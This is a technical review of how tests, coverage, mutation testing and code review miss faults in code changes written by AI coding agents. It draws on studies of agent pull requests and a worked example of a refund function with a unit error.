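# What Tests, Type Checkers, Specifications and Code Review Miss in AI-Generated Code Changes

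## Verification layers, oracles and what a pass means

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what people want. Projects divide this work among several checks, such as tests, type checkers and code review, and accept a change once it passes them. Each check examines one limited property, so a pass does not show that the whole change is correct, and a wrong change can pass every check a project has. This was already true when people wrote all the code, but it matters more now that coding agents, language models that work on a codebase with little human steering, write a large share of it.

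### From edit to release

A developer edits files in a copy of the project's repository, which stores its code and history, and saves the result as one or more commits, the recorded steps of that history. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to check the changes and merge them into the project. This usually starts automated checks, in which a server builds the program, runs the tests and reports a pass or a failure. Reviewers read the differences between the old and new code and may ask for corrections. A maintainer then merges the pull request into the shared code, and users receive the change in the next release.

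Agents can follow the same process. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent GitHub Copilot received an issue (a written request or bug report), wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent changed the code in another commit and replied.

Many agent pull requests receive no formal review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined 33,596 of them from December 2024 to July 2025. Only 24.2 percent received a formal review, and 39.7 percent drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. Of those that merged, 57.7 percent did so within six minutes of opening. That is enough time to run a quick test suite but not to read a large change carefully. Some developers may have read the agent's code before the pull request was opened,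 but the records cannot show this.

### Coding agents and their spread

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent edits files, runs commands and submits changes in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the language model. The model replies with requests to use tools, such as opening a file, replacing lines or running a command. The harness carries out these requests, in some configurations after asking the user, and adds the results to the conversation. This repeats until the model reports that the task is complete. The test suite is one of the tools, and an agent building a feature typically edits until the code compiles and then until the tests pass.

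If the agent has already run the tests and fixed the mistakes they exposed, passing the same tests again on the pull request adds little information, because most of the remaining mistakes are ones those tests do not expose. Careful human developers also run tests before submitting, but an agent can easily repeat the cycle of testing and fixing many more times.

The latest adoption figure comes from *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). On 16 October 2026, 26.3 percent of them had an instruction file for agents in their main folder, as did 59.6 percent of the 89 repositories with the most stars. Such a file shows that a project has prepared for agents, but not that agents wrote any of its code, and developers can use agents without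 one.

Robbes and colleagues count differently, combining files with the traces that agents leave in commits and pull requests. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that their estimates of adoption in a broad sample of projects rose from 15–19 percent in mid-October 2025 to 22–29 percent in February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts the range at 26–33 percent by early April, and at 72–76 percent among projects less than about eight months old.

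Every such count depends on traces that developers can switch off. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) used several signals to attribute 850,157 commits to the agent Claude Code. Searching for the agent's own account, a common method, would have found 3.3 percent of them. Private code is even harder to measure from outside, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

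### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on agents' changes in real projects uses one dataset, AIDev. Li and colleagues built it from 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 GitHub repositories. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier release with about half as many pull requests. Most studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only the subset includes comments, reviews and the changed code. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that new features make up 43 percent of the subset, bug fixes 24 percent and documentation 12 percent.

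AIDev's main weakness is its age. It covers December 2024 to 30 July 2025, and Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, found only one later update, which changed only metadata. The dataset therefore includes no model released since the summer of 2025, and its repositories belong to early adopters. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) also points out that a repository enters AIDev because a recognised agent opened a pull request there, so the repositories are not a random sample.

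The mix of agents is also uneven. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) counts 21,799 Codex pull requests in the curated subset and 459 from Claude Code. Codex came out in mid-May 2025, so pooled AIDev results are largely about one product in its first eleven weeks. The Claude Code count is low partly because the agent acts under the developer's own account, and according to *AgenTag* (2026), AIDev can recognise its pull requests only by a line of text that the agent appends. Much of its work also never goes through a pull request. Khosravani and Mockus estimate that a census of pull requests misses 79 percent of the Claude Code adopters they detect through commits.

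Comparisons with human developers need particular care. AIDev includes about 6,600 human pull requests, but they come from repositories with more than 500 stars and lack the changed code, so researchers have to fetch the code themselves or build another comparison group. *VeeReview* (2026) built its own group by looking for human pull requests in the same repositories as its 3,760 sampled agent ones, but found no eligible match for 2,194 of the agent ones.

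### The shape of agents' changes

The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement about whether agents make bigger changes than people. The newest figures come from *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese et al., 2026), which covers 114,134 pull requests gathered outside AIDev, from 391 mostly small Java repositories. The median pull request with agent involvement changed 93 lines of Java, compared with 52 for human pull requests. Both groups had medians of three Java files and two commits, but the median time to merge was 0.6 hours with an agent and 9.7 hours without. Robbes and colleagues studied single commits in a wider range of languages and found a median of 31 added lines with an agent's help and 11 without.

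Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found the reverse. Among the merged AIDev pull requests they analysed, those written by humans had more commits, touched more files and deleted more lines than those written by agents. The difference in lines added was smaller. However, they used AIDev's human sample, which requires repositories to have more stars, so the result mixes differences between authors with differences between repositories.

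Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, removed much of that mixing by comparing 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, drawn in equal numbers from the same periods of the same Python repositories. Most differences shrank to small or negligible, and their direction depended on the agent. Claude Code's pull requests changed more files and lines than their human counterparts, and Copilot's changed fewer. Devin's contained more commits and Codex's fewer. The claim that agents write larger changes therefore holds only for some agents and some kinds of project.

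Agent and human pull requests also differ in content, at least for early Claude Code. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled by hand the purposes of 213 merged Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 and 221 human ones, mostly by the same developers. Of the agent's pull requests, 39.9 percent served more than one purpose, against 12.2 percent of the human ones. The most common combinations paired tests with new code, a bug fix or a restructuring, so these pull requests included some of the tests used to check them.

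### Layers, blind spots and the gap

A verification layer is any check that accepts some changes and rejects others. Examples include test suites, type checkers, proof checkers, human reviewers and contract tests, which check that a component still meets the recorded expectations of the components that call it. A layer's blind spot is the set of wrong changes it accepts.

A pipeline usually merges a change only if every layer accepts it. The wrong changes that get through are then the ones that lie in all the blind spots at once. With $B_i$ for the blind spot of layer $i$, the gap in a pipeline of $n$ layers is the intersection

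$$G = B_1 \cap B_2 \cap \dots \cap B_n.$$

Adding a layer can never enlarge this set, and it shrinks the set only if the new layer rejects a wrong change that all the others accept. Five layers with the same blind spot therefore miss the same wrong changes as one. The overlap between real blind spots has to be measured, because the miss rates of the separate layers are not enough to determine it. A layer that doesn't run catches nothing, so when a project merges an agent's pull request without review, $B_i$ for review contains every wrong change.

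A layer with a small blind spot can still be a poor one if it raises too many false alarms. A rule that rejects every change has no blind spot, but it is useless, so projects accept some misses to keep false alarms down. A layer's blind spot depends only on the layer, while its miss rate also depends on which wrong changes authors submit. A test suite that catches nine in ten of the mistakes people make in a project may catch a larger or smaller share of an agent's mistakes, and that share can change again with a new model.

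A regression is a fault in behaviour that was correct before a change. For example, tidying up a previously correct function causes a regression if the function then miscalculates. A miscalculation in a new feature is a fault but not a regression, because the feature had no earlier correct behaviour. Some regressions are found only after the merge, and somebody then has to submit a fix.

### The oracle problem

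In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an observed result is correct, such as a test assertion that states the expected value. The oracle problem is that a complete and reliable oracle seldom exists. People know roughly what they want from a program, but no tool can compare code with that knowledge directly.

Each layer therefore compares the code with a substitute for the intended behavior. A test compares it with an expected value that somebody wrote down, a type checker with the declared types, a contract test with the recorded expectations of other components, and a proof checker with a formal specification. A reviewer compares it with the text of the request and their own understanding of the system. Even the rule that a program should not crash is an oracle, though a weak one.

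The substitute can be incomplete or wrong. If it doesn't cover some input or property, the layer accepts whatever the code does there, and the report shows the same green tick as for behaviour that somebody deliberately checked. If it is wrong, the layer accepts code that shares the error and, worse, rejects correct code, which puts pressure on the author to break it.

The previous version of a program can serve as a partial oracle for detecting regressions. A tester runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. This works only for behaviour that the change should preserve, and only where the old version was correct.

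The source of an oracle also matters, because an author who writes both the function and the expected value can put the same misreading of the request into both. This could have happened in the combined pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues counted, though it may not have happened in any of them.

### A refund function

A small example makes these ideas concrete. A shop pays back cancelled orders and keeps a percentage as a fee. One function takes the amount paid, in cents, and the fee, in percent, and should return the refund in cents:

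$$\text{refund} = \text{paid} \times (100 - \text{fee}) \div 100.$$

For a payment of 10,000 cents and a fee of 10 percent, the right answer is 9,000 cents, or 90 euros. A coding agent writes a version that divides by 10,000 instead of 100, so it returns 90.

The mistake is easy to make. Dividing by 100 handles the percentage, and dividing by 100 again converts cents to euros, so 90 is the correct refund in the wrong unit. A program that treats the result as cents will pay the customer 90 cents. The error can't be detected from the number 90 alone, and the agent's version would be right in a shop that keeps its accounts in euros. The change is wrong because of a decision about units that somebody made outside the function, and a layer can reject the change only if its oracle reflects that decision in some form.

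Even the correct formula doesn't specify how to round. With the same fee, a payment of 999 cents gives 899.1 cents, which the shop could round up or down. Later sections apply each verification layer in turn to the agent's version.

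## Tests: running a faulty line and detecting the fault

A test of the refund function could supply a payment of 10,000 cents and a fee of 10 percent and assert that the result is 9,000. The agent's version returns 90, so this test would fail. A weaker test could run the same function on the same input and pass. Projects usually judge how thorough their tests are by which lines the tests run, but a test must also detect the fault in a faulty line it runs.

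### Four steps to exposing a fault

A test exposes a fault only if all of the following happen:

1. The test runs the faulty code.
2. The faulty code puts a wrong value somewhere in the program's state.
3. The wrong value changes an output that the test can observe.
4. The test compares that output with a correct expectation and fails.

In *An analysis of test data selection criteria using the RELAY model*, Richardson and Thompson (1987) applied an early model of error detection to the choice of test inputs.

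Suppose the refund function adds the fee to 100 instead of subtracting it. A test with a fee of zero runs the faulty code, but 100 + 0 equals 100 − 0, so no value is wrong. With a fee of 10 percent and a payment of zero, the function computes 110 where it should compute 90, but multiplying either number by zero gives 0. With the same fee and a payment of 10,000 cents, the function returns 11,000, which is more than the customer paid. Even then, a test that asserts only that the refund is positive will pass.

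A test triggers a fault if it completes the first three steps, so that the output differs from the correct one. It detects the fault if its oracle also flags the difference. The agent's mistake, dividing by 10,000, is easy to trigger because almost any ordinary payment produces a wrong refund. Whether a test detects it depends on the test's expected value.

Real test suites miss bugs at different steps. In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the existing tests of Transformers and vLLM, two widely used libraries for running language models, against bugs that developers had fixed during 2024. The tests missed most of them. A missing test driver (the code that calls the part under test) accounted for 32 percent of the missed bugs, inadequate test cases for 42 percent and a weak oracle for 26 percent.

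### What coverage measures

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that at least one test runs. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur in at least one test. Every "if" has two outcomes, true and false.

Statement coverage and branch coverage can differ even in a tiny program. Suppose the shop adds a line before the refund calculation that sets the fee to 100 if it is greater than 100. A single test with a fee of 120 percent runs every statement, so statement coverage is complete. Branch coverage is only half, because no test has tried an ordinary fee, which would make the condition false.

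Diff coverage applies the same idea to a single change. It counts only the executable lines that the change added:

$$\text{diff coverage} = \frac{\text{added lines that a test runs}}{\text{added lines that a test runs} + \text{added lines that no test runs}}.$$

This is more useful than overall coverage for judging a pull request. A project with 90 percent coverage can merge a change that no test runs at all, and the overall figure will hardly move.

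All of these measures concern the first step. Branch coverage requires more varied inputs, which makes a wrong value more likely, but it doesn't measure whether one occurred. None of these measures depends on the oracle, so deleting every assertion from a test suite would normally leave its coverage unchanged.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing also covers the later steps. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every mutant. The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. Common ones replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison operator for another, alter a branch condition or delete a statement.

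The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. If they all pass, the mutant survives, which usually means that the tests would also overlook a real mistake of that kind. Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. In the line that caps the fee, changing "greater than 100" to "at least 100" has no effect, since it only adds a case in which a fee of 100 is set to 100. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so the score leaves it out. With $M$ mutants, of which $E$ are equivalent and the tests kill $K$,

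$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}.$$

No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. In practice people inspect the survivors, or accept a score that is slightly too low.

The table shows five mutants of the correct refund function, without the cap. Both tests use a payment of 10,000 cents and a fee of 10 percent, for which the original returns 9,000.

| Mutant | Result | Test asserting a positive result | Test asserting 9,000 |
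|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + fee instead of 100 − fee | 11,000 | passes | fails |
| Divide by 10,000 instead of 100 | 90 | passes | fails |
| Return 0 | 0 | fails | fails |
| Return the amount paid | 10,000 | passes | fails |
| Add instead of multiplying | 100.9 | passes | fails |

Both tests have full line coverage. The first test kills one of the five mutants, for a score of 20 percent, and the second test kills all five. The second mutant in the table is the agent's version, so the mutation report for the weaker test would have shown this exact mistake.

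The input matters as well as the assertion. A test with the same payment, a fee of zero and an exact expected value of 10,000 kills only three of the five. It misses the other two because, when the fee is zero, adding the fee instead of subtracting it and returning the amount paid both give the correct result.

A mutation tool starts from the existing program, which may be wrong. A test asserting 90 would pass on the agent's version and kill all five corresponding mutants, including the correct one, which divides by 100. A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the code, but not that their expected values are right. This problem becomes serious when a model derives the tests from faulty code.

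### Mutants and human mistakes

Real faults are often more complicated than a swapped operator, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions from the 1970s to connect killing mutants with finding real faults.

The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are nearly right. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, describes a competent programmer as one who understands the task well and whose program, if wrong, is "close" to a correct one. The coupling effect, described in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), is that tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones.

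Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran the classic test of these ideas on real faults in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without one test that exposed the fault. If the suite killed more mutants with that test, they counted the fault as coupled to the mutants.

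By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled. There were 480 pairs of suites, because some faults had several exposing tests. The extra test raised the mutation score in 362 pairs and statement coverage in only 222, so the mutation score reflected many improvements that coverage did not. Where the extra test ran no new statements, however, it killed only two more mutants on average, and in 40 percent of those cases it killed no additional ones.

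Just and colleagues examined the 95 uncoupled faults by hand. About a third of them needed stronger or new mutation operators. In one, a developer called the wrong one of two similar library functions, which searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. In another, a chart library inserted text into a web page without converting its special characters. For the other 63 faults, about 17 percent of all those studied, no obvious operator would have helped, for example because the repair replaced an algorithm. Mutation testing is weak on faults caused by missing code because a tool can only alter existing code.

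Stricter definitions give lower figures. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) graded the coupling between 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults and found that about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

Better mutants can narrow the gap. *On the Use of Large Language Models in Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared mutants written by language models with rule-based ones on 851 real bugs. GPT-4o's mutants led to the detection of 93.4 percent of the bugs, compared with 74.4 percent for the rule-based tool Major. But about a quarter of GPT-4o's mutants did not compile, while under 2 percent of Major's failed to.

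All of this evidence concerns faults written by people, and a language model may make different mistakes. In particular, it can write well-written code for the wrong task, which doesn't fit the description of a programmer who understood the task but made a small mistake.

### Hard faults in model-written code

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct study of mistakes by models. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote Python functions for four sets of programming exercises. Each model attempted every exercise ten times from the original description and ten times from a deliberately flawed one, such as an ambiguous or incomplete version. The researchers compared the outputs of the resulting 233,300 programs with those of a reference solution and found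 73,785 faulty programs.

They then discarded every fault with a difficulty below 0.75, where difficulty is the share of tests that do not trigger the fault. From the remaining 30,513 faults, they kept the hardest one for each model and exercise, which left 6,066.

A language model also wrote the pool of tests. To imitate a tester aiming for high coverage, the researchers drew tests from the pool at random, kept each one that raised statement coverage, and stopped when the selection matched the coverage of the whole pool. They built 100 suites per fault this way and did the same for branch coverage and mutation score.

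| Suites selected for | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The detection figures here, like the triggering figures, are averages over the 20 combinations of model and exercise set, so they give the 91 faults from the smallest set as much weight as the 3,925 from the largest.

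The three criteria performed about equally well, and the best one varied from one set of exercises to another. However, the suites detected only about one in twenty of the faults they triggered. For the rest, the inputs produced a wrong answer and the tests accepted it. In the largest set, the suites triggered around 80 percent of GPT-5-mini's faults and detected about 1 percent.

The mutation result is less surprising than it looks because Hamidi and colleagues count a mutant as killed when its output differs from the original program's, whether or not an assertion fails. Selecting tests by that score therefore favors good inputs regardless of the quality of the assertions. If Hamidi and colleagues had required a failing assertion, as Just and colleagues did, the score would also have reflected the fourth step. It still might not have helped much, because the assertions could have matched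 the faulty program's behavior.

To test how much the oracle mattered, the researchers took inputs that triggered a fault and had a model write new assertions from the exercise's description, without seeing the faulty code. For the suites selected by mutation score, average detection rose from about 2 to 8 percent, and in the best case from 1 to 29 percent. Detection didn't change for the other two kinds of suite. The paper attributes this to the inputs staying the same, but they also stayed the same for the mutation suites. The experiment suggests that writing expected values independently of the code helps, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

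### How far the result reaches

The detection rate of 1 to 2 percent applies to hard faults, so it does not mean that tests miss 98 percent of a model's mistakes. The researchers discarded 43,272 of the 73,785 faulty programs, or 59 percent, because they were too easy. About 16 percent of the faults were triggered by nearly all tests. An agent that runs a few tests while it works would probably remove many of these easy faults before submitting its change, so the hard ones may resemble the faults that remain in a pull request.

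Choosing hard faults lowers the triggering rate almost by definition, but it less easily explains why the tests failed to detect faults that they did trigger. The flawed descriptions may be part of the reason. If a description leaves a behaviour open, a program can differ from the reference solution and still reasonably fit the request, and a test author can't know which behaviour the reference solution implements.

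Hamidi and colleagues also suggest that mutants couple poorly with model-written faults, and that models therefore make different kinds of mistakes from people. This conclusion is much weaker than the detection result, because they infer it from how rarely the mutation suites triggered the faults. The 2014 study compared suites with and without an exposing test, but Hamidi and colleagues did not. They also did not include a matching group of hard human faults, and any fault that fewer than a quarter of tests trigger is likely to look poorly coupled, whoever wrote it.

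The exercises also ask for short Python functions, which the models wrote without a repository to explore. Stronger agents working on large projects may make different mistakes and write better tests.

### When coverage and mutation scores are useful

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, reached a more favourable conclusion in one setting. They gave 318 Java methods with known real bugs to 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The models wrote tests for each method twice, once from the fixed version and once from the buggy version, producing 101,123 tests in total. A suite detected a bug if one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one.

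When the models were given the fixed code, coverage and mutation scores were good guides to which models wrote better tests. Across 13 model settings, the share of bugs detected had a correlation of 0.86 with average branch coverage and the same correlation with average mutation score, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlations were weak within a single model's output, so a team could use these scores to choose a model for writing tests, but not to tell which of that model's suites would catch a bug. Thirteen data points are few, though the pattern was similar when the researchers held the number of tests per method constant.

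That check mattered because two earlier studies, mainly of human-written tests, had found that much of the apparent benefit of coverage and mutation scores came from suites having more tests. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this for models' tests, and they suggest a difference in study design as a likely reason. The earlier researchers drew suites of chosen sizes from all the tests in a project. In Zhao and colleagues' study, each suite was a model's attempt to test one method, and its size partly reflected how much there was to test.

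When the models were given the buggy code, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak in every comparison. Mutation scores were of no use there, because mutation testing requires tests that pass on the current code, and tests that expose the bug fail on it.

This fits the findings of Hamidi and colleagues, whose tests also came from faulty programs. Coverage and mutation scores give some indication of how well an agent's tests protect working code it is about to restructure, but little indication of whether a function it has just written is right. The protection for working code may also weaken over time. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models' tests reached 79.3 percent line coverage on unmodified programs, but their quality fell substantially once the code changed.

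### How much of agents' code the tests run

Both experiments assume that tests run the code in question, but in real agent pull requests they often don't. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from AIDev, whose data end in July 2025. Of the pull requests that changed non-test code, 49.6 percent also changed a test file.

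The researchers then rebuilt the projects where they could and measured diff coverage for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. They first removed any test changes the agents had made and found that the existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the agents' added executable lines in Java and 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the added lines. For these pull requests, passing the existing tests is evidence only that the rest of the program still works.

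Existing tests can't be expected to cover new features well, so the agents' own tests matter more there. In pull requests that changed both code and tests, average diff coverage was as follows:

| Pull requests | Number | Without the agent's test changes | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, all | 64 | 70.5% | 86.1% |
| Java, new features | 17 | 39.7% | 87.0% |
| Python, all | 605 | 24.8% | 34.5% |
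| Python, new features | 364 | 18.3% | 31.3% |

The agent's test changes raised diff coverage in only 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. In some of the others, coverage couldn't improve because the existing tests already ran every added line, which was common in Java but rare in Python. Among the Python pull requests with no gain, 74.8 percent added tests, but those tests ran none of the added lines that the existing tests had missed. A reviewer therefore can't assume that new tests in a pull request test the new code.

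Error handling was the least tested kind of code. Of the added lines in blocks that catch errors, 81 percent in Python and 86 percent in Java were never run by a test, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Such code runs only when something goes wrong, so a test has to cause the failure deliberately.

Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human pull requests, so their figures don't show that agents test less than people do. The Java projects they managed to build were smaller than most in the dataset. Codex wrote most of the pull requests in the initial sample, and more recent agents may do better. Diff coverage is an upper limit on what the tests can check, since they will run some lines whose results they check weakly or not at all.

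### How well agents' tests separate right from wrong

Two newer benchmarks evaluate the tests that agents write for a reported issue by running them on many wrong solutions. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,636 mutants of correct solutions to 800 real issues. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutants, imitating mistakes that models commonly make. Each mutant had to fail at least one of the project's own tests for the issue, and the researchers favoured mutants that passed several test suites written by a model.

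When seven models wrote tests from scratch, they killed on average 71 percent of rule-based mutants but only 40 percent of these agent-written ones. The gap is partly due to selection, because the agent-written mutants were chosen from those that had already fooled a model. On the 500 Python issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working inside Claude Code killed 72 percent of the agent-written mutants, while DeepSeek-V3.1 with a simpler harness killed 36 percent.

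A test suite that rejects all code kills every mutant, so Sun and colleagues also checked whether each suite failed on the original bug and passed on the correct solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5's suites did both for only 40 percent of the issues, so some of the mutants may have been killed by tests that would also reject correct code.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error with newer models. Its October 2026 benchmark contains 619 tasks and 82,579 real patches from coding agents. Of these patches, 27,749 were correct and 54,830 were wrong according to each task's official tests.

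| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% |

These agents caught most wrong patches but also rejected between a third and a half of the correct ones. Only 9.2 percent of the best model's suites reproduced the issue, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one. That standard is very strict, since a task has 133 patches on average. The researchers had also removed tasks that most models found easy.

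The rejection rates are far above the 1 to 2 percent in the study of hard faults. The newer models are stronger, and the wrong patches did not each have to be hard to trigger. The source of the oracle probably matters too. In *SWEPatchTest*, the agents wrote their tests from a description of the issue without seeing the patches they would judge, so they could not copy expected values from the patches.

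One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites was both too weak and too strict. The issue was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start when its configuration listed several default network addresses. The suite failed on the old code and passed on the reference solution, as it should. But it did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error message when the list was empty, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

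The issue mentioned neither behaviour, so it is debatable whether the first patch was wrong. The official tests also have gaps. *SWE-ABS* found that one in five AI-generated solutions counted as correct on a popular benchmark was wrong.

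## Tests whose expected results come from the faulty code

Whoever writes a test has to decide what the program should return. An easy way is to read the function, or run it, and copy the result. If the code is correct, the test is useful because it will fail if somebody later changes the behaviour by accident. But when the code is faulty, the test records the wrong result as the expected one.

Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty refund function also adds a test with a payment of 10,000 cents and a fee of 10 percent. The agent reads the division by 10,000, works out that the function returns 90, and asserts 90. The test passes and runs every line of the function. When a customer later complains about receiving 90 cents instead of 90 euros, a developer corrects the function so that it returns 9,000, and the test fails. The developer has to find out whether the correction broke something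 or the test was always wrong, and an agent told only to make the tests pass could put the fault back.

A fault-enforcing test passes on faulty code and fails once the fault is fixed. Such tests are older than language models. Tools such as EvoSuite, a test generator for Java, have long recorded a program's current outputs as the expected ones.

### Injecting faults into real pull requests

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model writes fault-enforcing tests. They simulated a developer who submits a faulty pull request, asks a model for tests and merges them without checking them. They used 145 merged pull requests from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had five steps:

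1. A tool created 60,780 mutants by altering the functions that the pull requests had changed, and other methods in the same classes.
2. The researchers ran the projects' existing tests and discarded every mutant that failed, because a project would probably not have merged it.
3. For each surviving mutant, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the correct and the altered function and had eight attempts to write a test that told them apart. The researchers discarded the mutants for which it failed, since many of these were probably equivalent to the original.
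4. The same model then wrote a test for each remaining fault. This time it saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed on the faulty code.
5. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

The two results put every test in one of four classes:

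| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In each project, the tests enforced the fault several times as often as they revealed it. One injected fault in SciPy inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise that error. Between 37 and 57 percent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3 to 9 percent of the fault-revealing ones.

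Much of the imbalance arises because test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and a fault-revealing test fails on that code by definition. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to classify them, but an ordinary generator would have discarded every test that revealed the fault. Of the tests it would have kept, 21 percent in SciPy, 11 percent in Qiskit and 29 percent in pandas were fault-enforcing.

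These figures are shares of the tests written for code that is already faulty. The fault-enforcing share of all generated tests is presumably lower than 8 to 17 percent, because most merged code should be correct where a test examines it. The faults were also mutants, which are often simpler than real mistakes, and they were kept only if the existing tests missed them and the model could detect them when shown the correct code. A stronger model might notice more faults by itself. A developer who read the SciPy test might also have wondered why an ordinary call should fail, but the set-up assumes that nobody reads the tests.

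### What happens to the tests later

The researchers followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests in the same projects. After each pull request, they put the original fault back into the current code and ran the test on the faulty and correct versions. At the end, 83 to 91 percent of the tests still enforced their fault. In nearly all the other cases, somebody had rewritten the faulty code, which removed the fault without any test detecting it.

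This persistence is partly a result of the study's design. A test that asserts a wrong answer will usually keep asserting it until somebody edits the test or the function, and the simulation has no step in which a user reports the fault. The rate at which the projects' own tests later exposed the fault is more informative. It was 36 percent of the followed cases in SciPy, but only 6 percent in Qiskit and 8 percent in pandas.

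The researchers also accumulated faults in the same codebase, starting with one faulty pull request and adding faults and their fault-enforcing tests from later ones, until some versions contained more than 20 faults. By the end, 83 to 92 percent of the faults still had a test enforcing them. The projects' own tests caught at least 14 to 30 percent of the faults, depending on the project. The figures could be as high as 34 to 57 percent, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present, and the researchers couldn't attribute those failures to a single fault. They describe the experiment as a deliberately adverse stress test. It added about one fault for every two pull requests, each already paired with a test that enforced it, so it doesn't estimate how quickly faults build up in real projects.

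### Tests written from buggy and from fixed code

Real bugs produce the same effect. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) again compared tests written from buggy and fixed versions of code, using the same 318 Java methods and 11 models as their study of coverage and mutation scores. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.8 percent of their tests were fault-enforcing, compared with 0.5 percent when they saw the fixed code. The share of tests that detected the bug was 3.0 percent with the buggy code and 8.5 percent with the fixed code.

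One of the methods compares two pieces of text and should return true if they have the same contents. The buggy version returned false when Java stored matching texts in different kinds of object. A model that read this version wrote a test asserting that the result should be false.

The share of fault-enforcing tests is lower than in the experiment with mutants. One likely reason is that the models wrote about 11 tests per method, and most of them used inputs for which the buggy and fixed versions give the same result. The results are less reassuring when counted by method, because on average 62 of the 318 methods received at least one fault-enforcing test and only 45 received a test that detected the bug.

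The models that detected the most bugs when they saw the fixed code also tended to write the most fault-enforcing tests when they saw the buggy code. The correlation between the two percentages was 0.72. A model that reads code accurately can predict what the code will return, which helps only if the code is right. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

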